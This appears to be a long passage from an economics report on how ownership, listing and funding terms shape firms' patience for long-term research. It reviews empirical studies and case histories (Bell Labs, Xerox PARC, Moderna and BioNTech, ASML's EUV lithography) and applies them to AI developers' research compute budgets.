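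Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, offer one explanation for the conflicting results. They studied natural gas producers, whose investment opportunities are unusually easy to compare. Private companies adjusted their drilling when it was cheap to start. When new opportunities needed a lot of capital, they sold the projects to listed companies that could raise the money, rather than drilling more themselves.

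The studies by Bernstein and Feldman are compatible, because a company can spend more on research while choosing more conventional projects. The studies by Asker and Maksimovic conflict. On balance, the claim that listing on a stock market makes companies invest too little looks weak, and listing may even increase research spending. There is better evidence that listing makes a company's own research less novel, though much of it comes from a single study design.

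Who the shareholders are may matter more. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, found that companies with more of their shares owned by institutions, such as pension funds, were more innovative. One possible reason is that institutions force lazy managers to work harder. If so, institutional ownership should matter least where competition already makes managers work hard, but Aghion and colleagues found that it mattered more there. They prefer the explanation that institutions look past one bad year, so managers can take risks without fearing for their jobs. Chief executives were indeed less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company.

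Asker and colleagues found the reverse for institutions that trade in and out quickly. Listed companies with many such shareholders were especially slow to respond to opportunities. Institutions may also simply be good at picking innovative companies. Aghion and colleagues used an instrumental variable and changes in policy to address this possibility, and still favoured their own explanation. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that answering to shareholders always shortens a company's planning horizon.

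### Fewer trials where results take longer

Cancer drugs allow a more direct test of time horizon, because the length of a trial depends on how long the patients are likely to live. Researchers can soon tell whether a drug extends the lives of people who would otherwise die within a year, but they may have to wait decades to learn whether a drug prevents cancer in healthy people.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, counted clinical trials for different cancers and stages of disease. They found about 12,000 trials for cancer that had spread through the body, about 6,000 for cancer that had not spread, and fewer than 500 for prevention. Roughly one patient in ten survives five years when the cancer has spread, compared with about seven in ten when it has not.

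Impatience is one explanation, and the patent system is another. A company usually patents a drug before testing it, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing, so every extra year of trials is a year less of protected sales. Suppose that two drugs would each earn 100 a year while under patent, and ignore the cost of the trials:

| | Late-stage drug | Early-stage drug |
|---|---|---|
| Years of testing | 5 | 15 |
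| Years of protected sales | 15 | 5 |
| Total income | 1,500 | 500 |
| Value today at a 10% discount rate | 472 | 91 |
| Value today at a 20% discount rate | 188 | 19 |

Even a perfectly patient company would earn three times as much from the late-stage drug. Impatience raises this to about five times at a 10% discount rate and about ten times at 20%. There would therefore be a shortage of long trials even without impatience, and researchers cannot tell from the number of trials how much each cause contributes.

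Cost also matters. Drugs for late-stage cancer are cheaper to develop, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*. Preventing cancer may also be a harder scientific problem than slowing it.

Budish and colleagues checked in two ways whether science alone explained why trials favoured patients with short life expectancies. They compared private trials with publicly funded ones, which face the same biology. Both favoured these patients, but private trials did so more strongly. The researchers also looked at blood cancers, where regulators often accept an early sign, such as a change in blood cells, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Companies did more research on these cancers than the patients' survival times would suggest. Neither comparison is perfect. For example, blood cancers may be easier to treat for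 other reasons. But together the comparisons make a purely scientific explanation unlikely.

Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the distortion.

They consider three remedies: accepting early signs that a drug works more widely, subsidising particular kinds of research, and redesigning patents. The first is most relevant to which companies can wait for results, because it shortens the wait without changing who owns the company. It works like the cheap early test that made Project B worth funding. But an early sign can mislead if a drug improves it without helping patients live longer.

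### Investors and employers who tolerate failure

Ownership is a crude measure of patience, since two venture investors can treat the same struggling company very differently. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured this difference by how long each investor had kept funding failing companies before writing them off. They then examined other companies that the same investors had backed and that had gone public.

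Companies whose investors were more tolerant of failure produced more patents, and more influential ones, especially where the risk of failure was high. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, the effect was much stronger when the investor arrived early, and it lasted for years after the IPO, when the investors had usually sold their shares. Tian and Wang think these investors shape a young company's culture, and that this culture persists after they leave.

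This seems to contradict the model in which tolerant investors choose safer projects. But Tian and Wang's sample includes only companies that reached an IPO, so the results omit any money tolerant investors spent keeping hopeless companies alive. An investor might also fund a doomed company for a long time out of stubbornness rather than patience.

Patience also varies with the state of the market. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared startups that first received venture funding in "hot" markets, when money was plentiful, with those first funded at quieter times. The hot-market startups were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and citations.

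Investor carelessness in good times would explain more failures but not better successes. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets investors still fund everything they would have funded anyway, and add more radical projects. The pattern was strongest among the most experienced investors, which also makes carelessness less likely. However, many startups that begin in a boom must raise their next round in a slump, when more of the weaker ones could fail. The survivors would then be stronger even if the original group was no more adventurous. Still, the result fits the idea that plentiful money makes experiments easier to fund, and it suggests that independent companies can pursue radical research without a rich parent company while the market stays hot.

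The clearest evidence on long funding terms comes from universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with others funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency. The institute funded people rather than specific projects, for several years at a time, and tolerated early failure. The NIH had shorter review cycles, specified what the research should deliver and rarely forgave failure at renewal.

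The study followed 73 Howard Hughes scientists, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the NIH scientists so that the two groups had similar records beforehand, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that the Howard Hughes programme raised a scientist's total publications by about 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by about 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also explored new subjects. They published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

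The Howard Hughes Medical Institute may have been good at choosing scientists who were about to do their best work, and comparing past records cannot fully rule this out. Its scientists also received more generous funding and a prestigious title, so the study tests the combined effect of these benefits and the longer funding term.

A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of employment terms. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could make small improvements to the previous manager's approach or try new locations and recipes, one of which was much more profitable. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of profits from all 20 rounds, and a third a share of profits from only the last ten.

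By the end, about 80% of the third group had settled on the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who earned a share throughout. The fixed-wage group did worse than the third group despite having complete protection from failure. Tolerating early failure therefore worked best when combined with a reward for later success, as Manso's theory predicts. But the task was short, and failure cost the players only a little money.

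An independent team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University registered a replication of the lemonade experiment with the same three groups, to run from March 2025 to April 2026. The registry lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

### Joining a larger company

None of this shows whether a research group becomes more patient when a larger company buys it. Laboratories inside big companies may differ from independent ones for many reasons, so Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared companies bought by conglomerates, which own businesses in several industries, with companies whose planned mergers fell through. The mergers were diversifying, meaning that they combined companies in different lines of business.

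Judging again by patents, the acquired companies produced fewer and less novel innovations after the merger than companies whose deals had failed. The decline was larger when the buyer moved money more actively between its divisions, even though such transfers might let a rich parent support slow research. The decline came largely from inventors becoming less productive after the merger, and much less from inventors leaving, whereas both mattered in Bernstein's study of newly listed companies.

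Seru also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let divisions control their own research budgets. A parent company's wealth might therefore help only if headquarters does not interfere with the laboratory. This finding is a correlation, though, and headquarters may give more freedom to laboratories that are already doing well.

In a follow-up working paper, Koh, Wang and You (2020) confirmed that acquired companies become less innovative than companies whose mergers failed. But they also found that conglomerates as a whole spent less on research than companies with a single line of business, yet got more innovation from each dollar. Conglomerates did best when their divisions used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated the research.

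These findings can both be true, for example, if a parent company moves the most promising work to another division, so that the acquired company looks worse while the whole group improves. But the two studies differ on decentralised control, since one associates novelty with independent divisions and the other associates productivity with coordination. Perhaps independence suits unusual ideas, while coordination makes work on familiar ones more productive. Neither study measured how long projects took.

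Large, profitable companies have not always pursued long-term research. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that the number of scientific papers published by large companies fell across a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. The value that scientific research appeared to add to a company also fell, while the value of patents held steady.

Arora and colleagues concluded that growing secrecy was unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in company publications. In a 2015 version of the study, they also argued that science had not become less useful for invention. They linked the decline to globalisation and to companies narrowing their range of businesses. The link to narrowing fits Nelson's view that companies with a broad range of businesses have more reason to do basic research. But the study describes trends over several decades, and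 many other things changed in that time.

Large companies can also learn from risky research they don't conduct themselves. In the working paper *From Failure to Innovation*, Zhang (2025) studied startups that failed after taking money from a large company's venture fund. These startups tended to hold patents in fields where the large company had none. The company later cited those patents and moved into neighbouring fields. A profitable company might therefore do little long-term research in its own laboratories and still benefit from a startup's long-term research, even when that research fails commercially. Counting only the company's internal projects would underestimate its support for such work.

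### What carries over to AI developers

The results about individual researchers probably apply best to AI developers. University scientists, lemonade sellers and venture-backed companies have little in common, but all three seem to have explored more when an early failure did not end their funding. OpenAI's system of asking executives for computing credits looks more like the NIH model than the Howard Hughes one, at least if executives decide on individual projects and review them often. Any developer, whether independent or part of a larger company, could give trusted researchers a fixed supply of chips for several years, but it would find that promise hard to keep when the same chips could serve paying customers.

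Using patents to measure research is a much bigger problem. AI developers can keep their training methods secret, so their best research may never appear in a patent. Many useful findings are also negative, such as that an idea works in small models but not in large ones. Repeating Bernstein's study with scientific papers instead of patents would not solve this, because a company might stop publishing for competitive reasons at about the time it went public. The share of research compute that goes to slow programmes would be a far better measure.

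Budish and colleagues' findings also need adjusting, because a secret training method has no 20-year patent running down while the company finishes its experiments. Much of the patent explanation therefore doesn't apply, which leaves impatience and the risk that rivals will find the method first. AI researchers can use tests on small models as early signs of whether an idea works. Ideas that show their value only at full scale lack such signs, much like cancer prevention, and developers are most likely to neglect them.

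Frontier developers also need far more money than almost any company in these samples. Much of the older work on listing treats research as dependent mainly on inventors, who may leave or lose motivation, but AI research also depends heavily on chips. The natural gas study is therefore more relevant than its subject suggests, because private companies in that industry passed up projects they could not afford. A listing might make OpenAI's researchers more cautious while also paying for experiments the company could not otherwise run.

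Google looks little like the acquirers in Seru's study. It uses DeepMind's models in its search engine and cloud business, so the two are much more closely related than companies in different industries. Koh and colleagues' results for related technologies may be a better guide, and they are more favourable to integration.

Asker and colleagues' test could be applied directly to Alphabet by measuring how strongly its share price reacts to unexpected earnings. The shares fell 11% after its October results, but one fall is too little evidence. Cash burn worsened in the same quarter, so investors may have been reacting to the size of the spending rather than the missed revenue. The test would also need many comparable companies, some of them private, and very few companies work at the frontier. Even if OpenAI lists in 2027 and its research changes afterwards, there will be no similar company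 to compare it with that filed in the same month and withdrew because the market fell.

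## Bell Labs, Xerox PARC, mRNA vaccines and chip lithography

Statistical studies seldom follow a research programme for more than a few years, but the history of a single technology can cover decades. AT&T and Xerox paid for Bell Labs and Xerox PARC out of their own businesses. Outside funders paid for much of the early work on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry instructions for the body's cells to make a protein, and on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on computer chips.

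| | Bell Labs | Xerox PARC | mRNA vaccines | EUV lithography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Telephone customers, through AT&T | Xerox's copier business | Private investors, drug companies, governments | Governments, chipmakers, and ASML, which makes the machines |
| For how long | 1925 to 1984 under the telephone monopoly | 1970 to 2002 as an in-house laboratory | 10 to 12 years before a first product | More than 30 years before a first product |
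| What came out | The transistor, the laser, information theory | The laser printer, Ethernet, the Alto computer | Two COVID-19 vaccines | Machines for making the most advanced chips |
| Who profited | AT&T and many users of its patents | Xerox from printers, mostly others from computers | The two developers, their investors and Pfizer | ASML, its shareholders and chipmakers |
| What ended the arrangement | The breakup of AT&T | Xerox's financial troubles | Income from vaccines | Income from the machines |

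### Bell Labs

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones in 1956. Its local telephone companies bought all their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which drew on research from Bell Labs. AT&T and Western Electric shared the cost of the Labs, with Western Electric paying about 60% in 1979.

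Most of this money came from telephone customers, who usually had no other company to switch to. Under rate-of-return regulation, regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a limited profit on its capital. As long as they accepted research as a cost, a failed project did little harm to AT&T's profits. Project B, the seven-year gamble in the earlier example, would have faced very little risk of cancellation there.

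When AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, so the company paid for research in many, from metallurgy to psychology, and assumed that the results would be useful somewhere in its system. By 1950 the Labs employed 6,000 people. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1% of the US total. The Labs produced the transistor in 1947, information theory in 1948 and the solar cell in 1954. Much of the work had no immediate use. A federal investigation in 1934 found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of the inventions they covered.

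Other companies were soon able to use those inventions. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, arguing that AT&T had shut competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

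Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited AT&T's. They compared 4,533 of AT&T's patents with others from the same year and technology that had as many citations before the lawsuit. Over five years, citations to AT&T's patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. Citations from startups and individual inventors rose by 32%, but those from large, old companies rose by only about 6%. AT&T had previously charged royalties of just 1% to 6% of a product's price, so small companies may have benefited more from no longer having to negotiate than from lower royalties.

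The increase began in 1955, before the decree took effect. Other companies could have expected compulsory licensing by then, because AT&T had proposed it in 1954, so the early start doesn't rule out the decree as the cause. The gap closed in 1960, when the average patent in the sample was due to expire anyway.

Watzinger and colleagues conclude in the published version of the study (2020) that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, AT&T still bought equipment from itself, and its local companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. A competitor could use AT&T's inventions for free and still have no customers. The same could happen in AI if an integrated firm published its methods but kept control of the main routes to customers.

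The 17% figure is weak evidence about the transistor, because the sample includes only patents from before 1949. In a separate case study, Watzinger and colleagues found that the lawsuit helped transistor technology spread faster. They quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who credited the lawsuit with allowing the commercial chip industry "to really get started". AT&T got better telephone equipment from the transistor, but the decree barred it from competing with the companies that made much of the profit from selling chips.

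After the settlement, AT&T's own follow-up work on the affected patents declined only modestly, whereas a company that depended on its patents for income might have cut research sharply. Watzinger and colleagues think regulation is the most likely reason the decline was so small. AT&T also shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only industry in which it could now sell its discoveries, as Nelson's argument about breadth would predict.

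In 1984 a second antitrust case separated AT&T from its local telephone companies. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs but lost the local monopolies that had helped pay for it. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting related to telecommunications rose by 19% after the breakup, because companies unrelated to AT&T patented more. It also found that AT&T's successors filed fewer patents but produced as many top inventions as before.

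The monopoly had therefore paid for long-term research at Bell Labs while discouraging research elsewhere. Patent data would not capture some of the losses from the breakup, such as work in physics or mathematics with no product in view. Bell Labs shrank over the following decades, but so did many other company laboratories as corporate science declined, so it is hard to say how much losing the monopoly contributed.

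### Xerox PARC

Xerox dominated the market for office copiers when it opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. By 1973, PARC's researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display. They also developed Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in the same building.

Xerox did not sell the Star, its commercial successor to the Alto, until 1981. A Star workstation cost about $16,500, roughly ten times the price of IBM's first personal computer, which launched the same year. Apple, whose engineers had visited PARC in 1979, released the Macintosh in 1984. Other companies made most of the money from personal computers.

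The laser printer, by contrast, led to a printing business that earned Xerox far more than PARC had cost. Gary Starkweather, an engineer, began working on it at Xerox's older laboratory in New York State, where managers discouraged the project. He moved to PARC in 1971, and Xerox launched its first commercial laser printer in 1977. PARC was therefore a good investment even for Xerox, but a single project accounted for most of the return. Xerox had waited seven years for it, as long as Project B takes to pay off.

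Chesbrough, in *Graceful exits and missed opportunities*, disputes the common claim that Xerox carelessly let its other inventions escape. He studied 35 organisations that left Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998 to sell technology developed there. Xerox at first let them go with little intervention, then dealt with them case by case, and later set up an internal venture fund. Eventually it kept only those that fitted its strategy. Some of the others raised outside capital and did well, including in areas that Xerox had considered marginal.

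The way Xerox made money made it hard for inventions to fit its strategy. It leased copiers and charged customers by the copy. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) found that Xerox judged its spin-offs by how well they suited this business, but the successful ones ended up making money in very different ways. A laser printer suited Xerox well because customers would use it to print pages, while a cheap computer sold once, through a shop, did not fit the business.

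Xerox could afford the research and wanted the results, but had trouble recognising their value. This differs from Arrow's replacement effect, because personal computers did not immediately threaten copiers. A rich parent company may have the same difficulty with AI research far from its main business, as Google might with AlphaFold.

Chesbrough's evidence has a limitation. An outside investor could afford to try an unfamiliar business with one small company, and many such companies failed. If Xerox had kept all 35 companies, it would have had to fund the failures too, and it could not have known in advance which ones to keep.

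The copier business also became less secure soon after PARC opened. A 1975 antitrust settlement required Xerox to license its copier patents, and Japanese manufacturers took much of the market with cheaper machines. Xerox nevertheless kept PARC for decades. It made the laboratory a separate subsidiary in 2002, after a financial crisis, and donated it to the research institute SRI in 2023. Xerox was quite patient about funding research under growing financial pressure, but much less successful at using it.

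### Moderna and BioNTech

A conventional vaccine usually contains a weakened virus or part of one. An mRNA vaccine instead gives cells the instructions for making a viral protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In principle the same method could deliver almost any protein, including one a patient's body fails to make. But the immune system attacks foreign RNA. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, published a way to reduce this reaction in 2005, and BioNTech and Moderna built on their work.

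Neither company had a profitable parent. BioNTech started in Germany in 2008, mainly to develop cancer treatments. Much of its money came from Thomas and Andreas Strüngmann, brothers who had sold their generic-drug company a few years earlier. It listed on the stock market in 2019, still without a product. For most of the years before that, its founders had one family of wealthy backers to persuade, so its position was a little like that of a laboratory inside a larger company.

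Moderna relied on more funders. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Moderna* lists no outside funding for the company's first two years, from 2010 to 2012. Drug companies then began to pay for access to its technology. The *Moderna timeline* from Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, includes agreements with AstraZeneca in 2013, Alexion in 2014 and Merck in 2015. DARPA, the American military's research agency, added a grant of up to $25 million. *Ego, ambition, and turmoil* (Garde, 2016) reports that Moderna also raised record sums from investors.

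Moderna's most advanced project was a treatment for Crigler-Najjar syndrome, a rare disease in which the liver lacks an enzyme for clearing a waste product from the blood. Patients would have needed repeated doses of mRNA, wrapped in tiny particles of fat to protect it. *Lavishly funded Moderna hits safety problems in bold bid to revolutionize medicine* (Garde, 2017) cites former employees and collaborators who said that the safe dose was too weak and that repeated injections of an effective dose harmed the livers of animals. Moderna delayed the treatment indefinitely and concentrated on vaccines, which need far fewer doses.

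The safety problem explains more of Moderna's switch from rare-disease treatments to vaccines, a nearer and less difficult goal, than its financing does. Garde's sources thought vaccines were too unprofitable to support the company's $4.7 billion valuation, so a company that wanted only to impress its investors might have gone on promising treatments for rare diseases. Moderna did face pressure to show progress, because it had to justify that valuation and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That pressure probably made it harder to stop and wait for a better way of delivering the mRNA.

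Moderna also kept working on treatments. In an update on its progress in 2017, it listed 16 vaccines and treatments in development, including some for cancer, heart disease and rare liver diseases. Moderna was trying to attract investors, so the length of the list does not show how much effort each programme received.

Moderna's large fundraising rounds gave it enough cash to last about four years without raising more. In January 2017 it had about $1.3 billion and planned to spend more than $300 million a year. This is the kind of protection against financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe. Moderna raised about $600 million more when it went public in December 2018.

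Although Moderna was generously funded, it did not tolerate failure. Garde's earlier investigation found that the company had fired people on the spot over failed experiments, and that talented employees had left. In Manso's model, punishing failure this way discourages people from trying new methods. Moderna succeeded anyway, perhaps because its scientists could turn to other uses of the same technology when one failed.

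American regulators authorised both companies' COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. By then BioNTech had been working for 12 years and Moderna for 10. Governments had helped pay for the final development and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Investors in 2012 could not have planned for a pandemic in 2020. The companies might not have been ready for one five years earlier, and without one their investors would have waited longer for a product.

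The mRNA case shows that research can continue for a decade without product sales or a rich parent company. Venture capitalists funded part of the work. Drug companies also paid for rights to particular treatments before anyone had proved that they worked, and those payments supported the general technology as well.

### EUV lithography and customers who invest

To make a chip, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print smaller circuits. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use almost perfect mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from droplets of molten tin, which a laser vaporises 50,000 times a second.

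Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented early results on extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986, but his audience doubted them. That year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs proposed similar work to the American government. A reviewer replied that the chip industry would never need features that small, according to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

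No single organisation funded the next 30 years of EUV research. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) describes how a manager at Bell Labs helped persuade the Department of Energy to fund research at its national laboratories. Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992. When the department's support ended a few years later, Intel kept the government researchers together with temporary funding, then led a group of companies that paid them $250 million. DARPA spent an estimated $1 billion on advanced lithography before it stopped in 2005. Each time the programme lost a major funder, another organisation had learned enough from the earlier work to continue.

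ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, began its EUV programme in 1997 and joined Intel's group in 1999. In 2001 it assigned only a small team and modest resources to building a prototype. It increased its spending after governments and chipmakers had paid for much of the evidence that the method could work. This was like splitting Project B into a cheap test and an expensive second stage, except that others had paid for part of ASML's test.

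The first prototypes shipped in 2006, and ASML delivered a production machine in 2013. Phones containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, had predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted that his prediction was 13 years off.

EUV was delayed partly because engineers kept finding ways to print smaller circuits with the older 193-nanometre light, although this took more and more steps. ASML estimates that a chip generation that needs nine EUV steps would need 34 with the older machines. The older method was slow and expensive, but it worked, and VerWey writes that this made EUV research less urgent. Similarly, while today's language models keep improving, an AI developer may have less reason to fund a possible replacement, however patient its investors are.

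In July 2012, ASML (2012) announced that it would sell shares to its largest customers, which would also pay for some of its research. Intel joined first, followed by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and South Korea's Samsung.

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Price of the shares | Contribution to research over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | About €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
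| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |

Only the money in the last column funded research. When Samsung completed the programme in August, ASML (2012) put the research contributions at €1.38 billion and the share purchases at €3.85 billion. ASML returned all the money from the shares to its other shareholders.

ASML's accounts make it hard to believe that the programme was a rescue, though histories of the company usually treat it as one. VerWey describes ASML as short of cash in 2012, and Hacker, in *How ASML took over the world*, calls the sale partly a desperate attempt to keep its research going. But ASML (2013) reported a profit of €1.1 billion for 2012, its second-best year, and €2.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of it. It also planned to raise its dividend, and a company desperate for research money is unlikely to have returned €3.85 billion to its shareholders.

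A better explanation is that the programme shared the risk. Chipmakers needed EUV, but ASML would have lost the most if it failed. Intel contributed to the research and also promised to order machines in advance, so ASML knew that at least one large customer would buy them. The results were open to every chipmaker, which would normally tempt each one to let its competitors pay. Joint contributions from the three largest customers reduced that problem. Their shares carried no votes except in unusual circumstances, so no customer could easily steer ASML to its own advantage.

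ASML still had to fund most of its research itself. The customers' contributions were about €276 million a year, while ASML was spending more than $1 billion a year on research by 2015. Hacker estimates that it had two-thirds of the lithography market in 2010, and its older machines were profitable. Like Google or Meta, it could use one product's profits to develop another. The customers added a shared commitment and a faster schedule.

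Intel, the customer that paid most, was not the first to benefit. In 2018, CDRinfo reported that Samsung and TSMC were preparing to use EUV the following year, while Intel was not expected to do so soon. Intel had also sold much of its stake. By September 2026, according to ASML (2026), Intel was using the next generation of EUV machines in volume production. The shares could be very profitable if kept. KED Global reports that Samsung's remaining stake had risen 17-fold in value, but TSMC had sold all its shares in 2015, before EUV reached the market.

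EUV is also evidence that owning every stage of production doesn't make slow research easier. ASML bought most of its parts from specialists because it lacked the money and skills to make them, while its main competitors, Nikon and Canon, made far more of their machines themselves. Hacker argues that buying parts spread the technical and financial risk, whereas Nikon and Canon had to solve most of the problems, and pay for the solutions, on their own. Canon gave up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon stopped developing EUV machines in 2011.

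ASML bought Cymer, which made its light source, after the light source had become the main obstacle. Teece's theory would predict this purchase, because the light source and the rest of the machine depended closely on each other.

### The failures beside them

Books about famous laboratories mostly look back at successes, and every slow success had lasting funding because it would have failed without it. Successes alone therefore don't show how often patient funding works. If 20 companies each funded a slow programme for 20 years and only one programme worked, a patient funder would have had a 5% chance of success at the start.

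Lithography is useful here because the methods that failed are also documented. In 1997 an American industry task force ranked the methods that might replace existing machines. It placed EUV fourth, behind X-ray, electron and ion methods, none of which replaced those machines.

IBM's work on X-ray lithography failed even though the company could pay for it out of a large, profitable computer business. IBM began early, when the method was the leading candidate, and NTT pursued the same approach in Japan. Both companies abandoned it after concluding that they could not solve the problems of making the masks. Canon also invested heavily in X-rays before stopping in 2001, and Nikon worked on an electron method until 2005. These companies were patient, but their methods still failed. The chip industry as a whole did well because different companies and governments had backed different methods,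 so variety may have mattered more in this case than any one company's patience.

For private investors, the best-known failure is Theranos, which started in 2003 and raised more than $700 million to develop blood tests that needed only a few drops of blood. Its investors waited more than a decade, but the technology never worked as described, and the company closed in 2018 after fraud charges. Fraud makes Theranos an extreme case, but it still shows that long funding can protect a bad project when outsiders cannot check the results. One of Garde's sources had to reassure friends that Moderna was not another Theranos, because Moderna was also secretive and had published little data on how it delivered mRNA. In 2016, an investor would have found it hard to tell whether such a company was making slow progress or wasting money.

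ASML's customers misjudged some of their own future needs in the same programme that supported EUV. Some of their money was for machines that could handle wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300, which would have let factories make more chips at once. Intel assigned €553 million of its research contribution to these larger wafers and only €277 million to EUV. ASML later paused the 450-millimetre work until it could see clear demand, as Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK* reported. An ASML spokesperson said much of the engineering would be useful in other machines, so the money was not all wasted.

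The opposite mistake, ending a programme too early, is harder to find because usually nothing remains to show that the programme would have worked. ASML nearly ended this way. Philips, the electronics company where it began, spun it out in 1984 after deciding that its machines would cost too much to finish, and four years later considered closing it. A single board member persuaded Philips to keep it because he worried about Europe's dependence on Asian technology. If he had failed, historians would probably remember the closure as sensible, if they remembered ASML at all. Famous successes therefore make long-term research seem to succeed more often than it does, but some of what was lost by ending programmes early is also missing from the record. These cases are not enough to tell which error is larger.

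### How far the cases resemble AI

Bell Labs is the weakest comparison for Google or Meta, though a common one. AT&T's customers had to pay for its research through their telephone bills, and regulators limited both its profits and its losses. Google can lose advertisers to a competitor, and its investors can object if it spends too much, but it keeps far more of the profit from a discovery. Google therefore has more reason than AT&T did to pursue profitable research, and less protection if that research doesn't make money. Xerox is a better match because it had a very profitable product, no guarantee that customers would stay, and research that often led away from its main business.

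Moderna had a kind of protection that AI developers lack. A drug company can patent a molecule, and a competitor usually needs its own trials before selling a different one. This let Alexion buy rights to a treatment years before it was ready. An AI developer would find it harder to sell a half-finished training method, because of Arrow's problem with selling information. Even if the developer had a patent, the buyer might change the method just enough to avoid it. Secrecy would protect the method for a while, but it would also make it harder to show investors that slow research is going well.

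EUV is protected differently, by how hard the machines are to copy. They have more than 100,000 parts, and an ASML engineer told the founder of a Chinese competitor that he could not copy them even with the blueprints. Much of the knowledge needed to build them is in the heads of ASML's employees and suppliers. AI companies have such knowledge too, but a researcher who changes jobs can take much of it along and test the same idea on another company's chips within weeks.

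Customer co-investment might work for some AI research. A group of drug companies, for example, could pay a developer to improve continual learning, with the results open to all of them. But the chipmakers had unusually good reasons to invest, because they knew roughly what they needed years in advance and hardly anyone besides their supplier could build it. Most AI customers can switch to another model when a better one comes out, so they have little reason to pay for research that may take several product cycles. Among AI companies, suppliers often support their customers financially instead. Google, as a supplier to Anthropic, takes on risk by guaranteeing some of the payments on Anthropic's data centres, and the money pays for computing power that Anthropic could use for either research or sales.

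## Company accounts and computing budgets

A developer's accounts show how much it spends on research in total and how soon it may need outside money. Until Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, most of the evidence about independent developers came from leaks. The leaked figures for 2024 are out of date, but they are still the most detailed breakdown of a frontier developer's computing power.

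### OpenAI's computing budget in 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September of that year. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on computing power for training and $1.8 billion on serving customers. It also listed $1 billion for research, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It then combined training and research, since it did not know how OpenAI distinguished them, and arrived at about $5 billion for R&D, compared with about $2 billion for serving customers.

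Epoch next estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of renting a chip. With 65,000 chips, 125 days and $2 an hour, all within Epoch's ranges, the run would cost $390 million. The low ends of those ranges give about $130 million, and the high ends give about $1.2 billion.

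For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of calculations in each run and converted it into money:

cost = calculations ÷ (a chip's top speed × the fraction of that speed it achieves) × the price of chip time

For example, if a training run needs 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is within Epoch's range for GPT-4o, and each chip achieves 30% of its maximum of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the run would take about 18.5 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $37 million.

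The final runs cost about $500 million in total, which is the tenth of R&D compute mentioned in section one. The weakest step is the guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Final runs would make up about 12% of R&D compute if the period were one year and about 8% if it were three.

OpenAI's audited accounts later leaked, allowing a rough check of Epoch's $5 billion figure. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that the company spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024, including staff. Subtracting Epoch's figure leaves a plausible $2.8 billion for salaries and everything else.

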